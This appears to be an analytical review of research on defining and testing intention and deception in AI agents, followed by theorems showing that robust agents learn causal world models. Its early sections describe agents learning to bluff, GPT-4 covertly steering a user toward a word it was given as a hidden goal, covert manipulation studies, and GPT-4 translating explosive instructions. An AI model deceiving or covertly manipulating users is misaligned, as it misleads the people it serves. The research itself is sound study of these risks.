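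In the signalling game, the agent learned to bluff when nothing prevented it, but learned the best honest policy with either method. Under the path-specific objective, the attacker's response no longer affects the defender's reward, so the defender can only earn a reward of 1 for choosing the action that suits its type.

In the second game, the agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal, and the target bets on the number. The agent usually earns utility when the target is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by steering the target to a particular wrong number. Shielding again produced the best honest policy, but the agent with the path-specific objective learned nothing, because it could earn utility only by influencing the target. Removing the path prevents an agent from teaching or informing someone as well as from deceiving them. This is a serious drawback for a language-model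 assistant, which is useful almost entirely through its effect on the reader.

The comparison provides little evidence about whether shielding would work for language models. Both games last one step, and their best policies can be worked out by hand. The check covers every possible circumstance, which is not feasible for open-ended conversation. It also needs a full causal model of the game and a safe starting policy. Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge most of these limits.

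### Dialogues with GPT-4

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* also includes experiments with language models whose goal was to be evaluated as truthful. Ward, Toni and colleagues report that their graphical results helped reduce deception in these models. The 2024 paper tests the definition of intention on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, without fine-tuning it. Ward and colleagues gave the model a prompt, then added words that made some outcome certain. If the meaning of its reply changed, they took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the outcome.

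| Situation | Added to the prompt | GPT-4's reply | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| User fears a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Changes from urging the user to call for help to recommending aspirin | It intended the user to seek help |
| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | The user suggests a banana | Stops hinting and agrees | It intended "banana" |
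| Same goal | The user suggests an apple | Keeps hinting at a banana | It did not intend "apple" |
| Same goal, but the user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | Moves on to hinting at a banana | It intended "monkey" as a means |

These are single dialogues, with no rates over repeated runs, so a change in the model's reply could be ordinary variation. The heart-attack example is also weak evidence of intention, because someone waiting for an ambulance needs different advice from someone who has not called one. A model that merely produced suitable text would change its reply too.

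The apple dialogue is more informative because it works as a control. GPT-4 changed its wording to mention the apple but kept steering the user towards a banana, though someone still had to judge that this was the same policy. Because the prompt stated the goal, the banana dialogues mainly confirm that GPT-4 could follow an instruction flexibly. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the dialogues are better read as a demonstration of a method than as findings about current models.

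Ward and colleagues also reinterpreted other researchers' experiments with reinforcement-learning agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for running right, at least not by itself. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin. These results are easier to interpret than those from changing a sentence in a prompt, because the researchers changed the environment itself.

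### Beliefs and intentions that a model may lack

The main objection to behavioural definitions is that they may credit a system with beliefs and intentions it does not have. Ward and colleagues give an example themselves. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Because the behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, the definition, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

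They offer two replies. GPT-4 may not have recognised at first that the instructions were for an explosive, in which case the definition gave the wrong answer because the researchers' causal model did not match GPT-4's. Or GPT-4 may have understood the request all along, and the explicit mention of C-4 shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, they say, the intention may have been real.

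Both replies depend on what GPT-4 believed or wanted, but the behavioural test was supposed to work without knowing that. Another control would help, in which the user mentions C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the mention of the explosive would explain the change, and the test would give no reason to attribute the intention.

More generally, they reply that the definition suits a system to the extent that the system behaves like a rational agent. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough because it adapts to a wide range of tasks. They cite Richens and Everitt's result that an agent able to adapt in this way must have learned a causal model of its environment. But their equivalence theorem assumes optimal behaviour after every intervention, and they concede that it is unclear how far this assumption holds for language models.

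*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This makes the definition hard to apply. Testing whether a model believes φ requires seeing what it does after learning that φ is false, but telling it that φ is false may also change many of its other beliefs or prompt it to role-play.

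A more modest reading of "intends" avoids part of the objection. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses words such as "belief" and "preference" only as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations. If we read "intends" the same way, to say that a model intends an outcome is to predict that it will act differently once that outcome is certain. Researchers can test that prediction without deciding whether the model has a mind. The word still suggests more than the test establishes, especially in questions of blame.

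### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Later evaluations of language models have mostly used simpler definitions. An influential one, from *AI Deception* by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), counts a system as deceptive if it systematically gives others false beliefs while pursuing some goal other than the truth. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites both this paper and the 2023 paper by Ward, Toni and colleagues, but leaves intent out of its working definition because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Instead, it borrows a functional account from the study of animal behaviour. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents playing the social deduction game *Among Us*. It mentions causal game models as background and treats deception as an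 action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes.

Work on manipulation has continued to treat covertness as part of the definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and measures it by how far the user's beliefs shift. This captures the effect on the user, but researchers in such experiments have usually given the system its hidden objective, so they have little reason to ask what the system itself intends.

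A brief search found no evaluation from these two years that applied the full causal definition of deception to a language model. The simpler definitions are adequate for many purposes. A regulator, for example, may care only whether a system misleads people. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that Park and colleagues' definition can be useful for classifying risks, but argues that it is too coarse to show that deception explains why a model acted as it did. That requires showing that the model chose a misleading reply because of the reply's expected effect on someone.

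The test for intention was designed to provide this kind of evidence, and some existing experiments could include it with little extra work. In *Four Bridges* (2026), language models play a game in which one agent has secret information and every agent is told to maximise its score. A panel of three other models labels the messages, and the researchers checked the categories against human annotation on 24 runs. They note that dishonesty can be a rational strategy in the game and that this does not make it less deceptive. An experimenter could add a condition in which the informed agent's score is fixed whatever the others do. If misleading messages became much rarer, that would be evidence that the model had sent them to raise its score.

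## 2024: the theorem that robust agents learn causal world models

Some of the definitions of intention and deception depend on an agent's own model of the world, which nobody can read directly from a language model. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their evidence consists of three theorems and a simulation with artificial agents, and they did not test a trained network.

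Richens and Everitt's conference slides give the example of a medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, treatments and diseases. In these records people take painkillers when they feel ill, so taking painkillers is a sign of disease. The assistant then has a user who always takes painkillers because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. If it has learned only the correlation, it may diagnose a disease the user does not have, but if it has learned why people take painkillers, it can allow for the prescription.

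Earlier work had shown what causal knowledge an agent needs if all its assumptions about a new environment take the form of a causal graph. Richens and Everitt wanted a result without that restriction, because neural networks can exploit many other regularities, and some of these might have allowed good decisions without any causal knowledge.

### The three theorems

The theorems concern a CID with one decision D, one utility U and a set C of environment variables, each with finitely many values. G is the causal graph and P the probabilities. Σ is the set of all mixtures of local interventions, a class of changes explained below. For each change σ in Σ, the agent adopts a policy π_σ.

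By Theorem 1, for almost all CIDs whose task is unmediated and domain dependent, if the policy π_σ is optimal in domain σ for every σ in Σ, these policies together determine the causal graph G and the joint distribution P over all the variables upstream of the utility.

Theorem 2: for almost all CIDs of the same kind, suppose that the agent's regret is at most δ under every change in Σ:

EU(π_σ) ≥ max EU − δ

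The policies then determine an approximate causal model with graph G′ and probabilities P′, where for every variable V

|P′(v | parents of V) − P(v | parents of V)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero. It grows in proportion to δ while δ is small compared with the best achievable expected utility.

By Theorem 3, anyone who knows G and P can work out an optimal policy for every soft intervention and any utility function of the decision and variables in C, provided that C includes every common cause of its members. If their probabilities are off by at most a small ε, they can work out policies whose regret grows in proportion to ε.

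Theorem 1 means that someone who knew what a perfect agent would do after every possible change to its environment could work out the environment's causal graph and all its probabilities. Theorem 2 extends this to good but imperfect agents, whose behaviour gives an approximate causal model that may lack some weak links. Theorem 3 is the converse, that a causal model is enough for acting well after any of these changes. Researchers already knew this for exact models.

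Richens and Everitt illustrate the combined result with a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases but causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients. To make good decisions on this ward and every other ward that differs in a similar way, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

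To make a single decision, an agent needs to know only which option is best, yet its choices across all the changes are enough to identify the causal relations even between variables it never observes. Theorem 3 covers any utility function, so an agent that is robust at one task has the information to do any other task in the same environment. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could help explain how training on a narrow objective leads to general competence. They add that an incentive to learn a causal model does not ensure that training will produce one.

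### What the theorems assume

A guessing game with invented numbers helps explain the assumptions. A hidden variable Y is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The agent guesses the value of Y and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so its best guess is 1.

A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as forcing a binary variable Y to 0 or swapping its two values. Richens and Everitt use local interventions because other kinds can make sense only for some graphs. For instance, making a sprinkler respond to the colour of the grass would create a loop, because the grass already responds to the sprinkler. They also let the observer hide some of the agent's inputs.

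A mixture applies each of several local interventions with a given probability. For example, it might force Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The agent knows q but not whether the intervention took place this time.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is told which change has occurred. This assumption makes the result more general. An agent that can cope with changes it isn't told about can cope just as well when it is told, because it can ignore the message. An agent that isn't told therefore needs at least the knowledge required of one that is.

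In an unmediated decision task, no variable is both downstream of the decision and upstream of the utility. The guessing game and medical diagnosis are unmediated, because a guess does not alter the facts. Watering a lawn is mediated, because the decision affects the utility through the grass. The 2024 theorems assume an unmediated task, so they do not cover any task in which an agent could have an instrumental control incentive, which requires a variable between the decision and the utility. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to mediated tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, later proved results that cover them.

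Domain dependence means that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. If a guess of 1 always scored 1 and a guess of 0 always scored 0, the agent would guess 1 whatever happened to Y, and its behaviour would carry no information about Y.

"Almost all" excludes environments with exact coincidences. In Richens and Everitt's example, X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and only the average affects expected utility, so the agent's choices do not depend on X. Such a coincidence has probability zero under any smooth distribution over the environment's probabilities and utilities. Near coincidences are less rare, and they matter for imperfect agents, whose behaviour may not reflect very weak effects.

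Finally, whoever reconstructs the model must know the utility function and the list of environment variables, and be able to find out what the agent would do after any change. The agent does not have to observe all these variables.

### Finding where the best guess changes

An observer who doesn't know the probability of 0.7 can recover it from the agent's guesses. The observer asks what the agent would guess if an intervention forced Y to 0 with probability q. Y is then 1 only if the intervention does not take place and Y would have been 1 anyway. The probability of this is 0.7 × (1 − q), and the best guess changes from 1 to 0 where

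0.7 × (1 − q) = 0.5

which gives q = 2/7. An observer who sees the guess change at 2/7 can reverse the calculation:

P(Y = 1) = 0.5 / (1 − 2/7) = 0.7

Now suppose that X causes Y. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 if X = 1 and 0.6 if X = 0. The agent sees neither variable. The observer sets X to each value in turn and repeats the procedure.

| X | Probability that Y = 1 | Value of q where the best guess changes |
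|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.7 | 2/7, or about 0.29 |
| Set to 1 | 0.9 | 4/9, or about 0.44 |
| Set to 0 | 0.6 | 1/6, or about 0.17 |

Because setting X moves the point of change, there must be an arrow from X to Y. The observer can also work out the probability a that X is 1, since 0.9a + 0.6(1 − a) = 0.7 gives a = 1/3. The observer now has the whole causal model without having seen either variable.

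Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the method with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. The general proof uses the same idea. Let Δ be the unknown difference in expected utility between two decisions after some change. The observer mixes in, with probability q, an intervention that fixes every variable and reverses which of the two decisions is better. The difference under that intervention, Δ′, follows from the utility function alone. The two decisions are equally good when

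(1 − q) × Δ + q × Δ′ = 0

so finding q gives Δ. In the game, Δ = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and Δ′ = −1, which again gives q = 2/7.

The proof works backwards from the utility. It first recovers the probabilities for a variable that directly affects the utility, by setting all the other variables to each possible combination of values. The next equation then has only one unknown, the probability for a parent of that variable, and the process continues up the graph. Some variables, such as a patient's symptoms, may affect the utility only because the agent observes them. For these, the observer hides the agent's other observations and uses the same method.

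As with Carey's sprinkler and grass, observational data would not settle the direction of this arrow. X and Y would have the same joint probabilities if Y caused X, with X equal to 1 in 3/7 of cases where Y is 1 and in 1/9 of cases where Y is 0. Setting X would then have no effect on Y. Suppose that an intervention sets X to 1 and forces Y to 0 with probability 0.35. If X causes Y, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, and the best guess is 1. If Y causes X, the probability is 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, and the best guess is 0. So no training method that uses only observed pairs of X and Y can guarantee the right guess without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of generalisation. In their talk, they connect it with the question of what data would produce a robust and ethical language model.

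### Agents that make mistakes

An imperfect agent may change its guess somewhere other than 2/7. In the game, the cost of a worse guess is the difference between the probabilities of the two values. This is at most 0.1 as long as the probability that Y = 1 lies between 0.45 and 0.55. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 can therefore change its guess anywhere between q = 0.21 and q = 0.36, and the observer's estimate of 0.7 can come out anywhere from roughly 0.64 to 0.78. For a general regret limit δ, the estimate lies between

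0.7 / (1 + δ) and 0.7 / (1 − δ)

so for small δ the error grows in proportion to δ, as Theorem 2 requires.

Mistakes can also hide an arrow. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, an observer who knows that the regret is at most 0.1 can still be certain that X affects Y, though only just. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65, an agent could change its guess at q = 0.3 in both cases without exceeding that limit, so its behaviour would show no effect of X. Richens and Everitt's procedure includes an arrow only if the observed behaviour would be impossible without it, so the recovered graph can lack weak arrows but contains no false ones.

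"Robust agents learn causal world models" tests a version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two binary latent variables, which the observer cannot see. The probabilities, the utility function and the direction of the arrow between the two variables were random. The simulated agent made the best decision, except when the worse option was within the regret limit, in which case it chose between the two at random.

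Richens and Everitt plotted three types of error against the regret limit: how often the procedure got the arrow wrong, the average error in the probabilities, and the worst error in them. They expressed the limit as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any change. For comparison, they plotted a method that guessed the arrow at random and gave each of the four combinations of values a probability of 1/4. With a regret limit of 30%, the procedure found the right arrow in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for a random guess. The errors seemed to grow less than proportionally with the limit.

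The simulation confirms that the method can work with agents that are far from perfect, but its agent chose at random whenever either option was acceptable, so its mistakes tended to cancel out. In the guessing game, random guesses between q = 0.21 and q = 0.36 would put the estimated point of change at 2/7 on average. A trained system may have a consistent bias, such as a preference for one answer, which would not cancel out however many questions the observer asked. The simulation also had only two variables and gave the procedure the correct utility function.

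### Two older theorems

The idea that successful control requires a model goes back at least to Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They considered a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, that responds to events in a system so as to keep the outcomes steady. They measured steadiness by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower the more the probability is concentrated on a few of them. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as small as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each event in the system with one fixed action. In symbols, its actions R follow from the system's events S by a mapping

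h: S → R

The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same event with actions that led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from one action to the other could make the outcomes more concentrated and lower their entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can do equally well by always using one of them.

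Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping". Richens and Everitt point out that this mapping can be trivial. In the guessing game, an agent that always guesses 1 is optimal as long as nothing changes, and its behaviour shows only that Y is at least as likely to be 1 as 0. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary.

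Richens and Everitt present their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the earlier result. It requires much more of the agent, which must do well after many changes instead of in one fixed situation. But it yields a graph with probabilities, and it holds approximately for agents that are not optimal.

The result can also be compared with the causal hierarchy theorem of Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which concerns a ranking of questions in three levels: seeing, intervening and counterfactuals. In almost all environments, the answers at one level are not enough to answer every question at the next.

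A good decision-maker does not obviously need a causal model, because deciding well may require knowing only which decision is best, not the answers to all questions about interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all environments, the best decisions after every local intervention determine all the other answers. Neither their theorem nor the causal hierarchy theorem implies the other.

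The result does not extend to the third level, counterfactuals. By Theorem 3, an agent needs only the probabilities at the second level, interventions, to choose the best policy. Carey's two lawns differ only in their counterfactuals, so the same policies are optimal on both, and an observer could not tell the lawns apart. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also places the 2024 theorems at the level of interventions.

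Critics had doubted the usefulness of causal definitions of harm, deception and incentives because the necessary causal models are hard to learn. Richens and Everitt reply that sufficiently capable agents must have learned such models, and that observers can extract them. An extracted graph would be enough to apply the graphical criteria of incentive analysis. But the definitions of response incentives and instrumental control incentives involve counterfactuals, which weakens the argument because the extracted model would not always be enough to determine whether a particular agent has one of these incentives.

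### What it means to have learned a model

The theorems show that someone who knew the agent's policy for every change in the environment could calculate a causal model from it. In a corollary, Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, and they specify that the policy is what the agent has learned. In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues use the same phrase and describe the world model as encoded in the agent's policy.

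The theorems do not imply that the network stores a representation of the variables and arrows that researchers could find by looking inside it, or even that it uses this representation to make decisions, though "learned a causal world model" can also suggest these stronger claims. Levine notes that the theorem leaves open how the agent represents the model, or whether it represents it at all.

Suppose a program plays the guessing game by guessing 1 whenever q is below a threshold, which is 2/7 when X is left alone, 4/9 when X is set to 1, and 1/6 when X is set to 0. This program makes the best guess in every situation in the table, and an observer can calculate the full causal model from its rules. But nothing in the program represents an arrow, and the probabilities 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 1/3 do not appear in it. We can say the program has learned a causal model only in the sense that its rules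 contain the information needed to calculate one.

A program of this kind would be impractically long for a large environment. Each binary variable has four possible local interventions, including leaving it alone, so ten variables have 4¹⁰, or more than a million, combinations, even before counting mixtures of interventions. A causal model would usually be a far more compact way to produce the right decisions. This is a good reason to expect a very robust network to contain something like a causal model, but this argument about memory and efficiency is not part of the theorems. Nayebi treats recovering a model from behaviour and proving that an agent needs a certain internal structure as separate problems. For a different class of tasks, he proves that agents with low average regret must keep track of certain distinctions in memory.

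Some of Richens and Everitt's less formal statements are easy to read in the stronger sense. For example, they write that there is no robust control without "understanding", although they define this as learning a causal model. They hope people could extract an interpretable causal model from a system that controls something humans do not yet understand, such as a fusion plasma. The theorems support this hope in principle, because the model can be extracted from the system's decisions without reading the network's weights. However, this requires observing those decisions under a vast range of interventions, and the 2024 talk lists extracting models from agents as future work.

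*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer imposes a model on a system from outside, so the model is not merely a property of the system. In the 2024 theorems, the observer supplies the list of variables, and the recovered model uses them even if the network divides up the world differently.

The proofs do not establish when the agent acquired its causal knowledge, because they use only the policy it ends up with after each change. An agent that knew nothing about Y could practise in each new version of the guessing game until it found the best guess. Its guesses would change at the same values of q, and an observer would recover the same 0.7, but the information would have come from practice after the change. To conclude that the agent already had the causal knowledge, one must assume that it adapts without retraining, which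 is the case Richens and Everitt emphasise.

### How far this applies to language models

The theorem's assumptions are far stronger than anything researchers have measured in a language model. The regret limit has to hold for every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. A typical evaluation tries a limited number of changes and reports an average score, which can be good even if the model fails completely after some of them. Nayebi calls the limit on maximum regret a much stronger assumption than his own limit on average regret.

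Suppose a developer wants to recover the causal model behind a language model that sorts bug reports by their likely cause. Sorting is an unmediated task, since the label does not change the bug. With ten binary variables, recovering the probabilities for one direct cause of the utility means setting the other nine to each of their 2⁹ = 512 combinations and finding where the model's answer changes in each case. To check the regret, the developer also needs to know the best possible answer every time.

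The proofs assume unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy. A language model usually samples its answers, so the developer would have to ask each question many times to estimate how likely each answer is. Levine lists the number of experiments needed for a reliable reconstruction as an open problem.

The developer must also tell the model about every change, including its probability. If the model misreads the description or makes an arithmetic error, its regret goes up even if its knowledge of software is sound. If the description explains how the variables affect one another, the model may work out the answer from the prompt, and its success would then be weak evidence of what it learned in training.

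The assumption of a known utility function may be the hardest to satisfy. In the guessing game, a change of guess at q = 2/7 implies a probability of 0.7 only if both correct guesses are worth the same. If the agent valued a correct guess of 1 twice as much as a correct guess of 0, it would switch when the probability that Y = 1 fell to 1/3. The same change at 2/7 would then imply that

P(Y = 1) = (1/3) / (5/7) = 7/15

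or about 0.47. As Levine points out, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, and behaviour alone cannot separate them without further assumptions. A developer who does not know what a language model is aiming at therefore cannot use this method to find out what it believes.

The theorems give a condition under which an agent must have a causal model. A system that fails the condition may still have one, so none of this shows that language models lack causal models. Determining whether trained networks have them requires experiments on the networks themselves, which form a separate body of evidence.

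Richens and Everitt also expect that agents robust to a smaller set of changes will reveal part of the causal structure. Testing a language model on two variables is much more realistic than reconstructing the full causal structure. An experimenter could state the scoring rule, describe interventions on one variable, and check whether the model's answers about the other change where they should. Correct changes would be evidence of causal knowledge about the two variables, provided the prompt did not give the relationship away. If the answers do not change where they should, the model will make worse decisions than necessary after at least some of those interventions.

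## 2025 to 2026: extending the theorem to agents that change their environment

The 2024 theorem covers only unmediated tasks, such as a guess or a diagnosis. Most tasks that language-model agents do are mediated, so the theorem leaves out the agents for which incentive analysis matters most. For example, an agent that repairs software edits the code, and the tests then score the edited code.

Researchers have since extended the result in two ways. Ceriscioli and Mohan still assume that the agent adapts to shifts, but they no longer restrict the result to unmediated tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues instead ask what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many goals in one unchanging environment. These papers contain theorems, worked examples and one simulation, but no tests of language models.

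### Adapting to shifts in a mediated task

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that agents able to adapt to distributional shifts must have learned the causal model of their environment, even when their actions change that environment. As with the 2024 result, an observer could therefore calculate the model from the agent's policies. Their algorithm queries an "optimal policy oracle", which returns the best policy for any shift the observer describes.

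*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a May 2025 workshop version by Ceriscioli and Mohan, has an example that shows how the algorithm works. The probabilities below come from that example, but the story is invented for this report. An agent forecasts whether a bakery will run out of bread, and scores 1 if it is right. Its forecast affects whether a queue forms early. The bakery runs out with probability 0.9 if there is a queue and 0.3 if there is not, but the observer does not know these numbers, or even whether the queue affects the chance of running out.

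The observer considers a shift that prevents any queue and finds the point where the best forecast changes, as in the guessing game. This gives a probability of 0.3 that the bakery runs out. The same method gives 0.9 after a shift that guarantees a queue. The two results differ, so there must be an arrow from the queue to the bread.

Fixing the queue stops the forecast from influencing the outcome, which makes this mediated task unmediated. In larger graphs, the algorithm works backwards from the utility, as the 2024 proof does.

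The workshop version assumes that the observer already knows how the decision affects the variables directly downstream of it. In the example, the algorithm infers how the queue affects the bread but takes the forecast's effect on the queue as given. This assumption may matter little for an agent that edits files, since the direct effect of an edit is easy to see. But when an agent sends messages to people, the direct effect may be a change in what someone believes, which is often what a safety researcher wants to know.

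Another assumption is that no single decision is best for every fixed setting of the variables that directly affect the utility. The forecasting task meets this condition, because the right forecast depends on whether the bread runs out. The sprinkler owner's task fails it, because if the grass is certain to be green, or certain to be brown, the owner does best to leave the sprinkler off and save the water. The workshop version's introductory example, a sprinkler with a penalty for use, appears to fail it for the same reason. Many agents' tasks have this structure, in which actions have a drawback and otherwise matter only through their results. Ceriscioli and Mohan note that in mediated tasks their condition is stronger than the domain dependence the 2024 theorem required.

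The conference paper also identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and find the best policies for other agents in the same environment. It applies the method to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. Ceriscioli and Mohan demonstrate the algorithm in single-agent and multi-agent settings, but the answers it uses come from an oracle, so the demonstrations are evidence about the procedure, not about trained systems.

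### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues start from a premise closer to how people use language-model agents. Their "goal-conditioned agent" receives a goal as input, much as a language model receives an instruction, and its policy turns the goal and the history so far into an action.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. P is the probability that taking a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. These transition probabilities do not change over time. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

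The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either in the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of such goals to achieve in order, and its depth, n, is the length of the list. A goal can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can succeed either by carrying out a series of repair steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

The agent does not have to be perfect. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

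P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest achievable P(success)

For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The theorem states that for any n greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P′ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P′ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

#### How a choice of goal reveals a probability

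As an invented example, suppose that a deployment command works 70% of the time when the agent runs it from a clean state. An observer who does not know this rate gives the agent a goal. The agent achieves it by starting with action A and then getting at most k successes in ten runs of the command, or by starting with action B and then getting more than k successes in ten runs. The agent has to return to the clean state before each run, and it cannot influence how many runs succeed. Its first action therefore shows which result it treats as more likely.

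| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

The observer raises k until the agent switches from B to A. A perfect agent switches at k = 7, and the observer estimates the probability as (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, a perfect agent would switch at k = 70, for an estimate of 0.695. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose any option that is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. With ten attempts, it could switch at k = 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

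Each attempt adds two items to the goal (returning to the clean state and getting a particular result), and the first action adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. To recover the whole model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. The agent only needs to be competent at the goals the procedure uses, which are a small share of all possible goals.

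#### Depth, failure and rare events

The error limit is largest for transitions with a probability of 0.5. Putting that value into the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth (n) | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 has the same guarantee as a perfect agent at depth 101. Even agents that usually fail at long goals therefore need accurate knowledge to succeed as often as they do. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

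The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a command deletes a database one time in a thousand, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability of deletion. The recovered model could therefore assign the deletion zero probability. A safety researcher would want to know about such events, but an agent can be very competent at goals of that depth without having learned about them.

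Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. Some researchers had hoped to avoid the difficulty of modelling the world by training systems to act without an explicit model. The theorem implies that if such a system becomes competent enough at goals that take many steps, its policy will contain a model of the world anyway, though it does not imply that the system uses that model to plan.

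#### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

An agent that only has to reach a state with its next action needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It will make the same choice whether two commands work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this type put no bounds on any transition probability. The same choices would be optimal if all actions had an equal chance of working, whatever that chance was from 0 to 1.

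The 2024 guessing game also lasted only one step, but its observer could mix in interventions with a known probability and use them as a measuring scale. In the 2025 procedure, repeated attempts provide that scale. MONA trains each action for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, so the theorem does not guarantee that this training will produce a world model, though a language model may already have learned one from text.

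#### A simulation with 20 states

The experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. The researchers trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then recovered the transition probabilities with a simplified version of the procedure. The table gives the average error for some of the settings.

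| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error at first, but beyond a depth of about 50 they make little difference. By then the main limit is probably how much the agent knows, since more experience still helps.

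Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked, which suggests that good average performance can be enough. But these agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The procedure had no access to this internal model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour when the agent has one. It does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

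### Why shifts require more causal knowledge than goals

The 2025 theorem recovers transition probabilities, which contain less causal information than the graph in the 2024 theorem. Richens and colleagues show this with a state of two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within a single time step. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows the probability of each combination of X and Y after each action. Those probabilities are almost always compatible with either X affecting Y or Y affecting X.

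For example, suppose that after a restart a server is both overloaded and slow with probability 0.4, neither with probability 0.4, and each without the other with probability 0.1. An agent whose goal is a fast server only needs to know that a restart achieves this half the time, not why. Now suppose someone limits incoming traffic so that the server cannot become overloaded. If overload causes slowness, the chance of a slow server falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If slowness causes overload, because unfinished requests pile up, the chance stays at 0.5. To decide well after this change, an agent needs to know the direction of the causal arrow between overload and slowness.

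Handling new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a familiar one. If developers test a language-model agent on many tasks in one fixed software environment, the results could show that it handles many goals, but even a perfect score would not show that it knows which parts of that environment causally affect which others.

Transition probabilities contain some causal information because taking an action is a type of intervention. Nayebi specifies that if choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside, the recovered probabilities can be used to predict what would happen next under do(action). As with the 2024 theorem, the result generally doesn't extend to counterfactual questions.

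### Average performance and hidden states

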